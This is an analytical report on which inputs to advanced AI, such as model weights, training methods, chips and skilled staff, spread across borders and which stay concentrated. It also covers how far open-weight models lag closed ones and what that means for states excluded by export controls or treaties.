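# Which inputs to advanced AI spread between countries and which stay concentrated

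## The inputs to advanced AI and what makes an input spread

An advanced AI model is a very large collection of numbers, called weights, which a computer has adjusted step by step until the model predicts text well and carries out the tasks its developer wants. The weights fit in a file, and anyone with the file and enough suitable hardware can run the model to answer a question or work for hours on software. Companies in the United States build the strongest models, and Chinese companies such as DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot are some months behind.

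Making such a model and running it for a whole country takes much more than the file. Developers need methods, skilled people, specialised chips, data centres to house the chips and electricity to power them. All of these, including the weights, are inputs to advanced AI. Some cross borders in days, while others take years to build and stay with a few firms and states. This difference matters most to an excluded state, meaning one that others have cut off from some inputs through export controls or an international agreement that permits those inputs to its members.

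### How developers make and run a model

*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) sorts the technical inputs into data, algorithms and compute, which is the amount of calculation that AI chips can perform. People are a fourth input, since they produce the other three and run the whole process. Every stage of a model's development and use draws on these inputs, but in very different proportions.

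Work on a new model begins with experiments. Researchers train small models to compare ways of arranging the network or mixing the data, and keep what still works as the models grow. They also generate artificial training data and train models that the company never releases. This work uses most of the compute that developers buy for research and development. Denain and Wu (2026) estimate in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* that the final runs behind OpenAI's released models made up 9.6% of the roughly $5 billion the company spent on such compute in 2024. The shares were 12.3% for Z.ai and 22.6% for MiniMax, two much smaller Chinese companies that disclosed their finances when they went public. The final runs' share of the computation is probably higher than their share of the spending, because experiments leave chips idle more often than final runs do.

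The split matters for how fast capability can spread. A company that learns from its rivals which ideas work, through papers, rumours or the behaviour of a released model, can skip part of the search, so it should spend relatively more on final runs. MiniMax fits that expectation, but Z.ai does not. Even MiniMax's figure depends on a rough estimate for one family of models, and without that family the share could be as low as 12%. Followers plausibly do save on the search, but three companies are too few to show how much.

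The final training run produces a single model's weights. It requires thousands of closely connected chips, steady power, and engineers who can keep the system running when parts fail. Developers then train the model further to make it useful. In reinforcement learning, for example, the model attempts tasks and receives a score. Reinforcement learning uses chips less efficiently than the main run because the model has to generate answers before they can be scored.

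Releasing a model costs almost nothing compared with developing it, but the type of release determines who has the weights. The developer of a closed model keeps the weights and lets others use the model only through its own service, if at all. The developer of an open-weight model publishes the weights for anyone to download.

The last stage, inference, means running the finished model, and it continues for as long as anyone uses it. Sastry and colleagues estimated in 2024 that a single copy may need only a few dozen chips, while a popular service needs thousands. They judged that inference already took most of the world's AI compute, based partly on an older estimate by Amazon's cloud business that inference made up 90% of its own workload. A leading developer can still spend more on research and training. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the industry, draws on press reports to put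 Anthropic's 2025 compute spending at $4.1 billion for research and training and $2.7 billion for inference. A country that downloads an open-weight model avoids almost all of the research and training cost, but it still has to pay for inference in proportion to how much it uses the model.

### Four tests of whether an input spreads

Growth economists have long asked why a file travels and a factory stays put. Romer (1990), in *Endogenous Technological Change*, built a theory on the difference between rival and non-rival goods. One firm's use of a purely rival good prevents anyone else from using it, while its use of a purely non-rival good doesn't limit anyone else's. Romer contrasts a design with the ability to add. A second copy of the design costs almost nothing, but training a second person to add costs as much as training the first, and that person can only be in one place at a time.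 The Nobel Prize's *Popular information* (2018), which explains Romer's share of that year's economics prize, gives a machine and a trained engineer as examples of rival goods.

Romer works the point through with a maker of disk drives. The firm spends 10,000 hours of engineering time on a design, then builds a $10 million factory, hires 100 workers and turns out 100,000 drives a year. To double its output it needs a second factory and another 100 workers, but no second design. In symbols, let A stand for the non-rival inputs, X for all the rival ones and F for output. Multiplying the rival inputs by any number λ then multiplies output by the same number:

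F(A, λX) = λF(A, X)

In this equation, A stands for the weights, and X stands for chips, power and staff. Twice as many chips run twice as many copies of the model without a second training run. A country with the same weights as the leader but an eighth of the rival inputs gets an eighth of the output, and with no chips it gets nothing. An important qualification to this idealisation is that a country short of chips will presumably run its most valuable work first, so an eighth of the output may bring more than an eighth of the benefit.

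One test of how an input spreads is whether one copy can serve many users at once. Another is whether the holder can keep others out, which economists call excludability. According to Romer, excludability depends on law as well as technology. A software company, for instance, can encrypt its code or sue those who copy it. Whoever holds an AI chip can disconnect an unwanted user. This kind of control mostly fails for published knowledge. Sastry and colleagues cite the US government's unsuccessful attempt in the 1970s to restrict access to the RSA encryption algorithm.

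A state shut out of an input may still try to make its own, so whether an input spreads also depends on how long it takes to build from scratch. Finke (2026) reports in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* that the fastest completion of a leading-edge data centre took around four months, and that the quickest current plan for a gigawatt-scale one is 12 months. Those times assume that the builder can buy the chips.

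Finally, an input may lose value quickly as it ages, which puts anyone who obtains it once and cannot renew it at a disadvantage. Epoch AI estimates that the cost of running a language model at a fixed level of performance has fallen by a factor of between 9 and 900 a year, depending on the level. Chips also date quickly. By the start of 2026, Nvidia's H100, still the industry's yardstick, brought in less than a tenth of the company's AI revenue, according to The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026).

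For a state that wants it, a weights file does well on nearly all of these tests. One file can serve any number of users. Its developer can keep it secret but cannot take it back once it is published. Rivals who already have chips and skilled staff can often match it in months. An old file still works exactly as it did when it was released, though it falls behind newer models.

A chip factory, by contrast, is both rival and excludable. When it processes a wafer for one customer, no one else can have that wafer, and the factory's owner or government can refuse a sale. Building a new factory takes years even for an experienced firm, and longer for a country that lacks the specialised machines and the people who know how to run them. Unlike the factory, a chip design is non-rival, and Romer elsewhere lists it as such alongside chemical processes and mechanical drawings. A state could therefore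 steal the full design of a leading chip and still be unable to manufacture it.

Skilled people don't fit neatly into either pattern. An engineer's time is as rival as a machine's, meaning that it can serve only a limited number of places at once, but the engineer can take a job in another country. Whether an input is rival is therefore a poor guide to whether it can move.

### Months behind and share of the stock

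Two measures dominate discussion of who is ahead in AI. The first is the lag, which is how long it takes an open-weight or Chinese model to match a test score after a closed model first reaches it. On Epoch AI's index of general capability, open-weight models have trailed closed ones by an average of four months since January 2026. The second is a country's share of the world's stock of something countable, usually compute. Of the AI compute sold since 2022, about 72% has ended up in the United States and 10% in China, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*.

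The same two countries can look nearly equal when one lags the other by four months, and very unequal when their shares are compared and the ratio is seven to one. A lag is a suitable measure for things that are made once and then copied, while a share suits things that users have to divide between them.

The ratio between two countries' stocks can be converted into a time lag if both stocks grow at the same steady rate. If both double every D months and the leader has R times as much as the follower, the follower has what the leader had D × log₂(R) months earlier. New AI computing capacity worldwide doubles about every nine months, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*. If both countries' stocks grew at that pace, a seven-to-one ratio would mean China was a little over two years behind in compute, compared with a few months in models.

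Converting the ratio into a lag in months can also mislead. If the doubling time stretched to 18 months while the ratio stayed at seven to one, the compute lag would double to more than four years, though neither country had gained on the other. And a constant lag can hide a widening absolute gap. If one country has 70 units and another has 10, the difference is 60. After both double, the difference is 120, but the lag is unchanged. A country that can add no chips does even worse, because its share of a stock that doubles every nine months halves in the same time.

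The two measures can also diverge in the other direction. A country that filled large data centres with imported chips but had no laboratory able to train a leading model would have a high share of compute and a long lag in home-grown models.

The lag is the better guide when a country needs a model to solve a problem once and can then apply the answer everywhere. The share is more useful when the country wants AI to do the daily work of millions of people, or to out-produce a rival that has the same model. Parity, meaning rough equality with the leading states in what AI lets a country produce or do militarily, usually involves some of both uses.

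### Excluded states and the promise to readmit them

Exclusion would affect countries very differently, and three cases cover most of the range. One is China, a large rival with its own chip industry. It is already subject to American export controls, and the consultancy BCG (2026) reports that it has responded by requiring state-funded data centres to use only domestic chips. The results so far are partial. DeepSeek tuned its V4 model to run on Huawei's chips but trained it at least partly on Nvidia's.

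The United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia are examples of a different kind of state, one with money and energy but no chip industry. The Emirates are planning a five-gigawatt AI campus in Abu Dhabi, and Saudi Arabia has announced about $33 billion of investment. Neither is excluded from buying American chips today, but both depend on them, and a refusal to sell would affect their next round of purchases.

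Some poor states have neither, and would go without them even if no one excluded them. *The Compute Hierarchy* (Ereli, 2026) lists what holds these states back: unreliable electricity, limited connectivity, too few technical staff and too little capital. In many low-income countries, only about 5% of people use AI.

The question of what spreads has become pressing partly because of proposals for international agreements on AI. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes that the United States and China lead a coalition that bans training runs above 10²⁴ operations, somewhat less than DeepSeek used for its R1 model. Any cluster larger than 16 H100-equivalents (a unit equal to the rated performance of one H100 chip) would have to be in a monitored facility. States outside the coalition would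 face export controls on chips and on the means of making them. A related text from If Anyone Builds It, *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, would let only its parties own or operate the chips and factories that could lead to superintelligence. The commentary in *Article VI AI Chip Production Monitoring*, from the same source, presents that right as a reason to join. Outsiders could still rent monitored chips in member states, unless the members decided to stop that too.

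Finke notes that the limits in most such proposals are meant to end eventually, because broad restrictions also give up AI's benefits. Part of the bargain is therefore a promise that states accepting restrictions now will regain access later. To a state, that promise is worth the difference between what it would have once readmitted and what it would have got anyway by waiting. The promise is worth a great deal if the decisive inputs stay with a few holders, but little if weights, methods and chips all reach the state within a year or two regardless. In that second case, the threat of exclusion is weak for the same reason. Whether a state would believe the promise is a separate matter of treaty design.

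The answer matters to the members too. Scher and colleagues think that if only the US paused, the nearest Chinese company might catch up in around six months, and that under a US–China agreement without enforcement elsewhere, the next-closest developer would probably catch up in a couple of years. Finke recommends a notice period for withdrawal of only four months because of the danger that an outsider has acquired enough chips and is starting to build a data centre for them. Both judgements depend on which inputs the outsider can get. Controlling chip sales could extend the couple of years considerably if chips are the scarce input, but would add little otherwise.

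The same promise would also be worth more to some countries than to others. China's domestic chip industry is growing anyway, which gives it an alternative to imported chips. A Gulf state such as Saudi Arabia could use readmission to get data centres working within a year or so. A country without reliable power would gain little from the right to buy chips it cannot afford. Access to AI infrastructure for permitted uses, another offer that Scher and colleagues mention, would be more useful to it.

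## How model weights spread and how far behind open models are

Weights are the easiest input for an excluded state to get, because they are only a file. Its size depends on how many weights, or parameters, the model has and on how many bits store each one. For a model with 3 trillion parameters at 4 bits each, the sum is:

3 × 10¹² parameters × 4 bits = 12 × 10¹² bits = 1.5 terabytes

A line that carries 1 gigabit (10⁹ bits) a second can transfer a 1.5-terabyte file of model weights in about 3.3 hours. The file would also fit on a single portable drive.

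The leading open-weight model at the start of December 2026, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Beijing company Moonshot AI, is close to this size. TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026) reports that it has 2.8 trillion parameters, about 104 billion of them active at any one time. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes it as a further-trained version of Kimi K3, the company's July model. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3* lists a 4-bit format for that earlier model's weights, and Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about new releases, gives the download size as 1.56 terabytes, which would take about three and a half hours on the same line. The file for K3.1 Pro may be larger, since its download page, Moonshot AI's *Kimi-K3.1-Pro*, is labelled "8-bit precision". At a full 8 bits per parameter, it would be 2.8 terabytes and take a little over six hours.

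### Release and theft

Outsiders get a model's weights when the developer publishes them or someone steals them. Moonshot opened K3.1 Pro to users of its own service on October 23, 2026 and published the weights on November 4. Published weights spread quickly. On the day the K3 weights appeared in July, Willison found seven companies selling access to the model through OpenRouter, a marketplace for AI services. People who download the weights may not need American chips, because Huawei has announced support for running K3.1 Pro on two of its own systems.

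K3's licence requires a company that sells access to models to get a separate agreement with Moonshot before any commercial use if the company and its affiliates take in more than $20 million over 12 months. Such a condition works against firms that a court can reach, but a government that already has the weights can ignore it. A developer has more control over what goes into the weights before release. Moonshot cut hacking data before it released the K3.1 Pro weights, according to *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026).

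Theft is the only way for an outsider to get the weights of a closed model. *Securing AI Model Weights* (Nevo, Karpur and colleagues, RAND, 2024), the standard reference on the subject, lists 38 ways to attack a developer's weights. It estimates how feasible each would be for attackers ranging from opportunistic criminals to well-funded states, and defines five levels of security. A developer at level 3 can keep out criminal gangs but can't reliably stop skilled government hackers.

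*OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn* (Faisal, 2026) cites a December 4 *Financial Times* report in which two people familiar with the matter place OpenAI and Anthropic at or just below level 3. *Closing the AI Security Gap* rates frontier companies in general about the same. RAND has since extended its framework from weights to algorithmic insights, the ideas that make training work better. These are harder to protect because they exist in code, documents and people's heads, and can leak through a conversation.

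A security rating describes how hard a theft would be, not whether one has happened. File size also matters much more to a thief than to someone downloading the model openly. A hacker who had to stay below 1 megabit a second to avoid notice would need about 139 days to take 1.5 terabytes, while an insider might copy it to a drive in an afternoon. Even a successful theft yields only one version of one model. It could put a state ahead of every open release for some months, but the state would have to steal the next model too to keep its lead.

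### How far open models trail closed ones

A state that relies on published weights is at least as far behind the frontier as the best open model. Estimates of that lag from 2026 range from about two months to ten, and differences in method explain most of the disagreement.

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) gives the shortest figure for the lag. It counts the days from when a closed model with at least the same score first became publicly available to when the open model's weights were published. The scores come from a general index by the testing firm Artificial Analysis. By this method, K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind on November 4, because Claude Fable 5.1 had reached its level on September 1. By December 3, no better open model had appeared, so the lag had grown to 93 days.

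A lag is therefore at its lowest on release day, and it grows by a day every day until another open model narrows it. Kimi K3, for example, was 95 days behind when its weights came out on July 27, and the K3.1 Pro weights followed 100 days later. If no other open model had beaten K3 in between, its lag would have reached 195 days and averaged about 145 days, or nearly five months.

Epoch AI's estimate of four months is an average over every day from January 1 to May 28, 2026, which may explain much of the difference from Raschka's estimate of two. For each day, Epoch's researchers took the best open-weight model available and found the most recent date when the leading closed model was not significantly better. Because test scores are noisy, they recalculated the index many times from resampled results. They used a lenient standard, counting an open model as level with a closed one if it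 scored higher in at least 5% of the recalculations. When they required the open model to have the higher score outright, the average lag rose to six months.

Noisy scores make it hard to tell how far behind an open model like Kimi K2.6 is. Moonshot released it in April 2026, and it scored 151.6 on Epoch AI's index, between GPT-5 from August 2025 (150.0) and Gemini 3 Pro from November 2025 (153.5). But the plausible range for K2.6 ran from 148 to 159, wide enough to include several models from early 2026.

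In an earlier estimate, published in October 2025, Epoch AI put the average lag since January 2023 at about three months, with a 90% interval from 1.1 to 5.3 months. Individual lags varied far more. DeepSeek-V2 took about 14 months to catch up with GPT-4, while Meta's Llama 3.1 405B rated level with the best closed model available in the summer of 2024. The increase from three months to four is weak evidence that the gap has grown, because the interval is wide and the method changed.

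#### Public and private tests

The longest estimates of the lag come from tests whose questions developers can't easily see. A 2026 analysis of 17 benchmarks, nine public and eight private, set a series of score thresholds on each test, usually every five percentage points. It then measured the time between the first closed model passing each threshold and the first open model doing so. Open models were 4 to 6 months behind on public tests and 8 to 10 months behind on private ones.

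The most likely explanation is that developers of open models tune them more heavily to well-known tests, either by training on similar tasks or by leaving test questions in the training data. Epoch AI gives the same reason for thinking that its own estimate may be too low. Two other problems could make the private tests overstate the gap. To keep the questions secret, testers often run Chinese models through third-party hosts, and a badly configured host can lower the score. Some private tests are also not fully private. OpenAI had access to questions from FrontierMath, a mathematics benchmark, which could have raised the scores of closed models. Neither problem seems large enough to explain a gap that is almost twice as long, but no one has measured their effect.

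The private figure probably better reflects what an excluded state would experience, since the state's own problems won't appear in any published test. The state may also want the model for work that tests cover poorly.

#### What the index averages

A single score can also hide large differences between skills. *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership* (Franzen, 2026) reports figures from Artificial Analysis in which K3.1 Pro scored 67% on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of practical command-line work, up from K3's 13%. On a set of physics research problems, it rose only from 23% to 25%. In Moonshot's own comparison, K3.1 Pro nearly matched Claude Opus 5.5 on Terminal-Bench 4.0 but scored 38 on a scientific version of the test, where GPT-6 Astra scored 68. A country using open models would thus have a short lag if it mostly wants software, but a longer one if it wants scientific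 research.

Kimi's open models look weaker in real use than in test scores. K3.1 Pro came fourth overall on Artificial Analysis's Intelligence Index at launch. But *月之暗面 2.8 万亿参数 Kimi K3.1 Pro 开放权重，登顶 Agent Arena 开源模型榜* (问舟, 2026) reports that it ranks 13th among all models on Agent Arena, though it was still the highest-ranked open model there. Agent Arena scores models on signals from more than 17,500 real work sessions, such as users' complaints and failed commands. In *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) found that K3 scored higher than Claude Fable 5 on their own tests, but they still preferred Fable for daily work, partly because of the software that Anthropic has built around it.

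#### Release dates and the trend

All these estimates count from the day a model became available, although closed developers may have had it for much longer. According to Cloutier and colleagues, GPT-4 came out 218 days after OpenAI finished training it, and the comparable delay for Claude Fable 5 was up to 114 days. Open developers also wait, but usually not as long. K3.1 Pro was 52 days behind rather than 64 when counted from the launch of Moonshot's own service. The lag between finished models is therefore longer than the published figures, even without counting models that companies never release.

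Whether the lag is shrinking depends on which closed models the open ones are compared with. Cloutier and colleagues divide recent language models into eras and measure how long open models took to match the first leading closed model of each. For models that reason step by step, this took 8.5 months. For agents, which carry out long tasks with software tools, it took 4.8 months to match Claude Opus 4.5 and six months to match GPT-5.2. They conclude that the catch-up time halves with each era. But OpenAI and Anthropic released a new model every 51 days on average during the latest era, so an open model that matched the first one was still well behind the newest. In the 17-benchmark analysis, which compares open models with the best closed models at each date, the gap was smallest around January 2025, when DeepSeek released R1, and has grown since.

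In *Open models in perpetual catch-up*, Lambert (2026) judged in February that open models' lag was holding steady at about six months. Lambert thought a lag of six to nine months was the most likely outlook and expected open models to stay close only in coding. K3.1 Pro's later success on coding tests fits that view reasonably well. The evidence doesn't support a confident claim that the gap is widening or narrowing, and a state planning around open weights would do best to assume a lag of four to ten months, shorter for software and longer for unfamiliar problems.

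### Why firms publish weights and why they stop

The current lag will last only while companies keep publishing the weights of models that are expensive to train. One reason they do so is that they can still profit, since few customers can run a model this large themselves and most pay someone to do it. Moonshot's annualised revenue had passed $1 billion by August 2026, up from $300 million in June, and it earns much more abroad than in China, according to 虎嗅网's *Kimi最大迷思是，它什么都想要，但卡是有限的* (2026). Publishing the weights may help attract foreign customers, who can then test and adapt a model or have a local company host it, without sending data to a Chinese service. K3's licence also helps Moonshot collect a share from large hosts.

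Companies also release model weights to influence what others build. When Meta's Llama was the best open model, researchers in both the United States and China used it for their experiments, and Lambert argues that their work then shaped later models. Alibaba's Qwen has since taken over that role. For a company without the best model, being the default choice of researchers and start-ups can be worth more than the little it might earn by charging for access.

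That calculation can change when a company has a stronger model to sell. Meta led open-weight development in 2024 but offered Muse Spark, its main model of April 2026, only through its own service. Muse Spark scored 155.1 on Epoch AI's index, 3.5 points above Moonshot's Kimi K2.6, so publishing its weights would have given Meta's competitors a better model than any they could get from Moonshot. The commercial motive is an inference from Meta's position, and safety concerns or a change of leadership could have led to the same decision.

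Alibaba fits this explanation less well. It has published many smaller Qwen models but withheld the weights of its flagships, Qwen3-Max in September 2025 and Qwen4-Max in November 2026. Qwen3-Max scored 144.9 on Epoch AI's index, slightly below the 145.8 of a smaller Qwen3 model that Alibaba had published two months earlier. The score for Qwen3-Max is very uncertain, but it is not evidence that Alibaba had a lead worth protecting. Alibaba may want its largest customers to use the flagship through its cloud business, while the smaller models keep developers interested in Qwen.

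American companies that publish weights tend to keep their best models closed. OpenAI released gpt-oss-120b in August 2025, two days before the closed GPT-5, and the open model scored about nine points lower. Moonshot is unusual among leading developers in publishing its flagship. It is also preparing to sell shares to the public, and investors may eventually press it to keep its best models closed, as Alibaba has.

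### What a downloader depends on

Very few developers can supply weights near the frontier. The open models that attract attention used to come almost always from Meta, but Lambert found that by early 2026 all of them came from China. In December the best American open model was Amazon's Ergo, which Raschka put 177 days behind the closed frontier, compared with 93 days for K3.1 Pro. If Chinese developers stopped publishing, an excluded state would still have K3.1 Pro, but as that model aged the state's lag would rise towards the American figure of about six months. If all developers stopped, the lag would grow by a day every day and reach about 15 months after a year.

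Other countries also publish models, but these have generally been weaker. The United Arab Emirates' Falcon-40B scored 103.5 on Epoch AI's index in 2023, when GPT-4 was at 126. Money alone is evidently not enough for a country to join the small group of suppliers.

These suppliers also need far more compute than their users might expect. Epoch AI estimates that training Kimi K2.5 took 5.8 × 10²⁴ operations, which would take about five and a half months on 1,000 H100 chips running at 40% of their rated speed. A well-equipped state could manage such a run, but it would also have to pay for the experiments that come first. K2.5 is also already an old model. Its developer, Moonshot, is short of chips, according to a 虎嗅网 headline, and must divide them between training larger models and serving its customers.

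An international agreement could end the supply of new open models. Scher and colleagues propose limiting training runs to 10²⁴ operations, which is below Epoch AI's estimates for K2.5, DeepSeek-V3.2, Z.ai's GLM-4.7 and gpt-oss-120b. If the United States and China both joined, their companies could no longer train new models like these. An excluded state would keep the weights it had already downloaded, and these might not fall further behind closed models, because developers of closed models would face the same limit.

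A download also leaves out much of what produced the model. Lv (2026), in *Moonshot AI Says Kimi K3 Is World's First Open-Source 3T-Class Model*, reports that Moonshot published a technical report and three pieces of training infrastructure with the K3 weights. That is generous by industry standards, but it leaves out the training data and other things needed to repeat the training run. Willison notes that Moonshot itself calls K3 "open weight" rather than "open source". Downloaders can train the model further on their own documents or language, but they can't rebuild it from scratch or make a larger version in the same way.

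Downloading a model's weights also doesn't give a state the next version, which can be much better. Anyone could download K3 from July 27. Moonshot made K3.1 Pro from the same base without repeating the main training run, but it had to spend much more compute on reinforcement learning, prepare tasks from hundreds of fields and improve the systems that run them. K3.1 Pro came out 99 days after K3 and scored 55 on Artificial Analysis's Intelligence Index, against 44 for K3. A state that had K3's weights but none of those resources could only wait for Moonshot to publish again.

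## Published methods, replication and distillation

A state that doesn't want to wait for Moonshot's next release has to learn how developers make such models. A training method is non-rival, like a weights file, but harder to pass on, because developers write down only part of it and publish even less. Outsiders have to work out the rest from the finished model or through their own experiments. They can avoid some of this work through distillation, which means training a model on a stronger model's answers.

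### How a method reaches other developers

Papers and released code are the simplest ways for methods to spread. Google researchers described the Transformer, the network design behind almost all current language models, in a public 2017 paper. When Chinese companies rushed to build language models after ChatGPT's 2022 release, many started from Meta's Llama and its architecture, according to Stanford HAI's *Beyond DeepSeek*. Ideas now also spread from China to the United States. Luong (2026) notes in *Two Loops* that most Chinese labs publish their models' source code and weights. Hsiao (2026) reports in *US and Chinese AI labs are quietly building on each other's models* that prominent American developers are building products on these models.

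Rivals can also work backwards from a product. Anson Ho describes a case in Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026). In late 2020, DeepMind announced the results of AlphaFold 2, its system for predicting the three-dimensional shape of proteins, but it did not publish the full method until July 15, 2021. In the meantime, a small academic team built a similar system, RoseTTAFold, from a high-level description. The team knew that AlphaFold 2 used a single network to turn related protein sequences into a finished structure, and that the network used attention, a way of weighing which parts of the input matter to each other, but the team didn't know the detailed architecture or the training techniques. It published its paper on the same day as DeepMind, about seven months after the AlphaFold 2 announcement.

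RoseTTAFold came close to AlphaFold 2, averaging 80.3% against 90.2% on a measure of how well predicted protein shapes match real ones. Its training took four weeks on 64 older Nvidia chips, which Ho estimates was about half of AlphaFold 2's compute. Those 64 chips have roughly the rated speed of eight H100s, so the project, unlike a leading language model, would fit within the 16-chip limit on unmonitored clusters in the agreement that Scher and colleagues propose.

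Sometimes the most useful information is that an approach works, because a company that knows this can put much more effort into it. OpenAI released o1, its first model that reasons at length before answering, in September 2024 without publishing the training method. Within months, several other developers had their own reasoning models, including DeepSeek with R1. Ho compares this to the four-minute mile, which other runners managed soon after the first had shown it was possible. Ho has heard secondhand that Anthropic reproduced the result in only about two weeks.

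The copies may also have taken less compute to train. Epoch AI estimates that training R1 took 4 × 10²⁴ operations, compared with a speculative 4 × 10²⁵ for o1. The o1 figure assumes that OpenAI started from GPT-4o and used relatively little compute for the further training. If so, most of the tenfold difference comes from the models that the two companies started with, and it is weak evidence of how much compute it takes to copy reasoning itself. Like other lags counted from release dates, the few months between o1 and R1 probably understate the real lag.

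All of this depends on what leading developers reveal, and they reveal less than they used to. Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, note that OpenAI published details of GPT-2's architecture, data and algorithms in 2019 but almost none of GPT-4's in 2023. They think new methods from the leading labs now spread mainly through staff who change employers.

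OpenAI showed the same reluctance in November 2026, when it published the pretraining loss of its models since GPT-3.5. Pretraining loss measures how badly a model predicts text it hasn't seen. Pachocki (2026) wrote in *Perplexity and Intelligence* that OpenAI had to consider whether to publish, because the numbers would give competitors a clearer picture of where it stood. Raschka (2026) welcomed the release in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* as rare for a closed lab. Kaplan (2026) responded with Anthropic's own loss curve in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* and agreed that labs rarely share such data.

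These curves also show how much the models improved, but not why. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) calculate in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* that OpenAI's loss has fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than it did from 2022 through 2025. OpenAI may have found much better methods. In *gw's Shortform*, the forum user gw (2026) suggests a more ordinary explanation, that OpenAI failed to scale up pretraining for two years and then applied two years of accumulated research in a few larger runs. A rival can't tell from the curve which explanation is right, and couldn't learn OpenAI's methods from it in either case.

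Chinese developers publish more about their methods than the American leaders do. Moonshot, for example, published a technical report on K3. A newcomer can therefore probably learn more about training large models from the Chinese developers, but what it learns will be some months behind the frontier.

### Who gains when training gets cheaper

Better methods lower the cost of training for everyone who has them. Pilz and colleagues worked out what this does to the gap between large and small developers. In their model, a developer spends i dollars on training compute. The price of hardware determines how many operations that money buys, written f_h(i). The quality of the algorithms, f_a, then determines how much performance p those operations produce:

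p = f_a(f_h(i))

As hardware and algorithms improve, a given level of performance costs less each year, so more developers can reach it. Pilz and colleagues call this the access effect. A given budget also buys more performance each year, so the largest investors can reach higher levels than before, which they call the performance effect.

Suppose the two improvements together triple what a dollar buys each year. After four years, a dollar buys 3⁴ = 81 times as much. A capability that once cost $100 million to train now costs about $1.2 million, which a small company could afford. But a leader that still spends $100 million gets as much effective compute as $8.1 billion would have bought at the start.

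Tripling is in line with past progress in image recognition. Pilz and colleagues report that training a classifier to 93% accuracy on a standard test cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021, so the cost fell by a factor of almost four each year. They attribute the fall to AI chips, whose performance per dollar doubled about every two years (a factor of 1.4 a year), and to better algorithms, which halved the compute needed every nine months (a factor of 2.5 a year). A state cut off from new chips would get only the gain from algorithms.

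By the same arithmetic, if efficiency triples yearly, a developer with a tenth of the leader's budget reaches the leader's present level of effective compute after log 10 ÷ log 3, or about 2.1 years. If neither budget changes, the leader will still have ten times as much effective compute at that point.

In practice, leaders' compute budgets grow quickly. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) estimates that training compute for the largest models grows about fivefold a year. If methods also triple efficiency each year, the leader's effective compute grows 15-fold annually. A follower with a tenth of the leader's compute that matches this growth is about ten months behind (log 10 ÷ log 15 = 0.85 years). A follower that can add no compute still reaches today's frontier in 2.1 years, but by then the leader has almost 300 times the follower's effective compute. Many excluded states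 would be in the second position or somewhere between the two.

How much this gap matters depends on the task. Pilz and colleagues note that software has read handwritten digits with over 99% accuracy since the early 2000s, so extra compute no longer gives the leader a useful improvement and everyone else can catch up. In direct contests such as algorithmic trading, a small advantage over the competitor can be very valuable, and the leader may keep winning even when both sides have good models.

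### How fast methods improve, and at what scale

Estimates of how fast methods improve vary widely. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites a 2024 estimate that the compute needed for a given level of performance falls by a factor of two to six each year. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) uses scores from many tests and data on training compute to estimate a factor of about six, but its results for individual model families range from 1 to 50. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) pools four estimates into a central figure of about 2.5. One of the four concerns the compute needed to run a model rather than train it. For a fixed score on graduate-level science questions, that compute fell by a factor of 3.2 a year, after adjusting for better hardware.

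Small differences in the annual rate of improvement compound into large differences in cost. If the cost of the $100 million capability in the example falls by a factor of 2.5 each year, it reaches $2.6 million after four years. If it falls by a factor of six each year, it reaches $77,000, which individuals could afford, whereas $2.6 million would still limit the capability to companies and governments.

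These averages also assume that a better method helps every developer equally. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, tested that assumption by training small language models with older and newer methods. Most improvements saved about the same proportion of compute at every size they tried, and most saved less than half. The Transformer's advantage, however, grew as the target got harder. The LSTM, the older type of network it replaced, needed 7.9 times as much compute to reach an easy target for predicting text and 29 times as much to reach a harder one.

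Gundlach and colleagues extended that trend to 1.3 × 10²² operations, their figure for a notable model in 2023. At that scale, the Transformer's advantage was 352-fold. A 2022 correction to how developers divide compute between a larger model and more training data added another 3.7-fold gain, and it also helps mainly in large runs. In total, methods had improved 3,360-fold since 2012, and these two changes made up 88% of the gain on a logarithmic scale. For very small training runs, the total gain was below 100-fold and may have been as low as 20-fold, less than the 32-fold gain from a decade of better hardware.

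The result depends on a long extrapolation. The largest model in the experiments had 29 million parameters, tiny by commercial standards, and a small error in the slope would change the totals a lot. The study also stops at 2023, before reasoning models, and leaves out reinforcement learning.

Even if the numbers are right, a medium-sized state could still benefit from the Transformer. A cluster of 1,000 H100s running at 40% of its rated speed performs 1.3 × 10²² operations in about nine hours. The state would be at a disadvantage with newer methods that help only in much larger runs. Gundlach and colleagues point out that such a method may look unimpressive in a small experiment, or even make results worse, so a developer without much compute could discard it. That developer could still learn of the method from someone else's paper, which is one reason less publication by the leading labs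 hurts small developers most.

### Training on another model's answers

Distillation lets a developer benefit from a rival's training without knowing how it was done. The developer sends questions or tasks to the stronger model, the teacher, discards the bad answers and trains its own model, the student, to reproduce the rest. If the answers include the reasoning, the student can also learn how to approach a problem. In the original form of distillation, the student also learns from the probability the teacher assigns to every possible next word, but companies that sell access to closed models usually show customers only the finished text.

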